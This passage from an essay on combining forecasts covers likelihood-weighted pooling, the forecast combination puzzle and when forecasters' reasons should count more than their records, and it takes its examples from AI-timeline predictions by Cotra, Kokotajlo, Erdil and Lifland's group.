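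Pooling limits this kind of loss. Suppose a grader starts with equal weights on *N* forecasters and updates them by the undiscounted likelihood ratios as questions resolve. The pool's probability for the whole series of outcomes is then the average of the forecasters' own probabilities for that series, so it is at least 1/*N* of the best forecaster's. With two forecasters, the pool's probability is always at least half the better forecaster's, however many questions they answer. If the weights stay equal instead, that guarantee holds only for each question separately, so over ten questions the pool's probability could be lower than the better forecaster's by a factor of up to 1,024.

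Economists have found that weights fitted to past accuracy often produce worse forecasts than equal weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports an explanation by Smith and Wallis, who argue that when the best weights are close to equal, the error in estimating them is larger than the gain from using them. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, adds that the possible gain is often small. Researchers haven't settled on one explanation, according to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023).

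Estimating useful weights takes more data when the forecasters' errors have similar variances. If two forecasters make independent errors and the second's have 1.5 times the variance of the first's, the best weights are 60% and 40%, but equal weights give a pooled forecast with only 4% more variance. Weights estimated from *n* past forecasts will typically be off by about 0.48/√*n*, so they beat equal weights only when *n* is above about 23. If the second forecaster's errors have four times the variance, equal weights give 56% more variance than the best weights, and a few past forecasts are enough to do better.

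The four AI outcomes from 2022 count as about 1.6 independent outcomes, far fewer than 23. This is a good reason to keep the weights fairly close to equal unless the rivals' records are very different. For the tournament's two groups, a pooled forecast of 6.6% seems more sensible than 8.9%.

Even with equal weights, the pooled forecast depends on whom the grader includes. Cotra and Kokotajlo both used models that forecast AI from the growth of computing power. If ten more people with the same kind of model joined the pool, its median would move towards their forecasts without any new evidence. Giving each approach equal weight avoids this, though someone has to decide which approaches count as separate.

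The grader should also average the forecasters' probabilities for each date instead of their median dates. The three medians from the 2023 dialogue, 4, 13 and 40 years, average 19 years. If each forecaster assumed a constant yearly chance of AI arriving, their average probability would reach 50% after about 11.5 years, because Kokotajlo's forecast puts so much probability on the early years.

### When reasons should outweigh records

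Forecasters' reasons can matter more than their records when new evidence arrives that anyone can examine. Lifland and colleagues' model did not predict the speed-up they calculated from METR's figures in November 2026, so the model deserves less trust. But their new forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 relies on METR's estimate, and even someone who never trusted the model should take that estimate into account.

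They supported the new date with several calculations. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the calculations start from figures about the same company. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is too high, more than one of the dates will be too early. A reader should count the sources of evidence rather than the calculations, just as a grader counts event clusters.

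A reader can also examine why two forecasters disagree. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil gave a 50% chance that a particular model based on computing power captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of it, he would agree with Cotra, whose median was 13 years. At a constant yearly chance, a 13-year median means an 88% chance within 40 years. For his overall chance within 40 years to be 50%, he must have given only about 12% in the case where the model was wrong. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about whether to trust that kind of model, and evidence about the model would help more in judging between them than either person's past scores.

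Arguments alone seldom settle such disputes. In the institute's project on AI risk, the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's case well. The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust. Capable people with good forecasting records studied such arguments for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. That is a reason for caution if a reader finds one convincing, though a weaker reason if the reader has evidence they lacked, such as test results from after 2023.

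Erdil is similarly cautious about his own views. He compares this to betting a fraction of the Kelly stake, which means deferring partly to the market because one's own model may be wrong. He adds that share prices are hard to interpret as a forecast of AGI, since nobody is sure what they would look like if investors expected it soon.

A forecaster's revisions are also evidence of skill. Someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it, so over many revisions about half should go each way. On Epoch AI's podcast, Matthew Barnett asked his colleague Erdil whether he ought to "update all the way", since his changes seemed to point in one direction. Erdil had shortened his estimate for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. He replied that he hadn't revised often enough to suspect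 a bias. Two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance, so he was right that these two weren't enough to suggest one.
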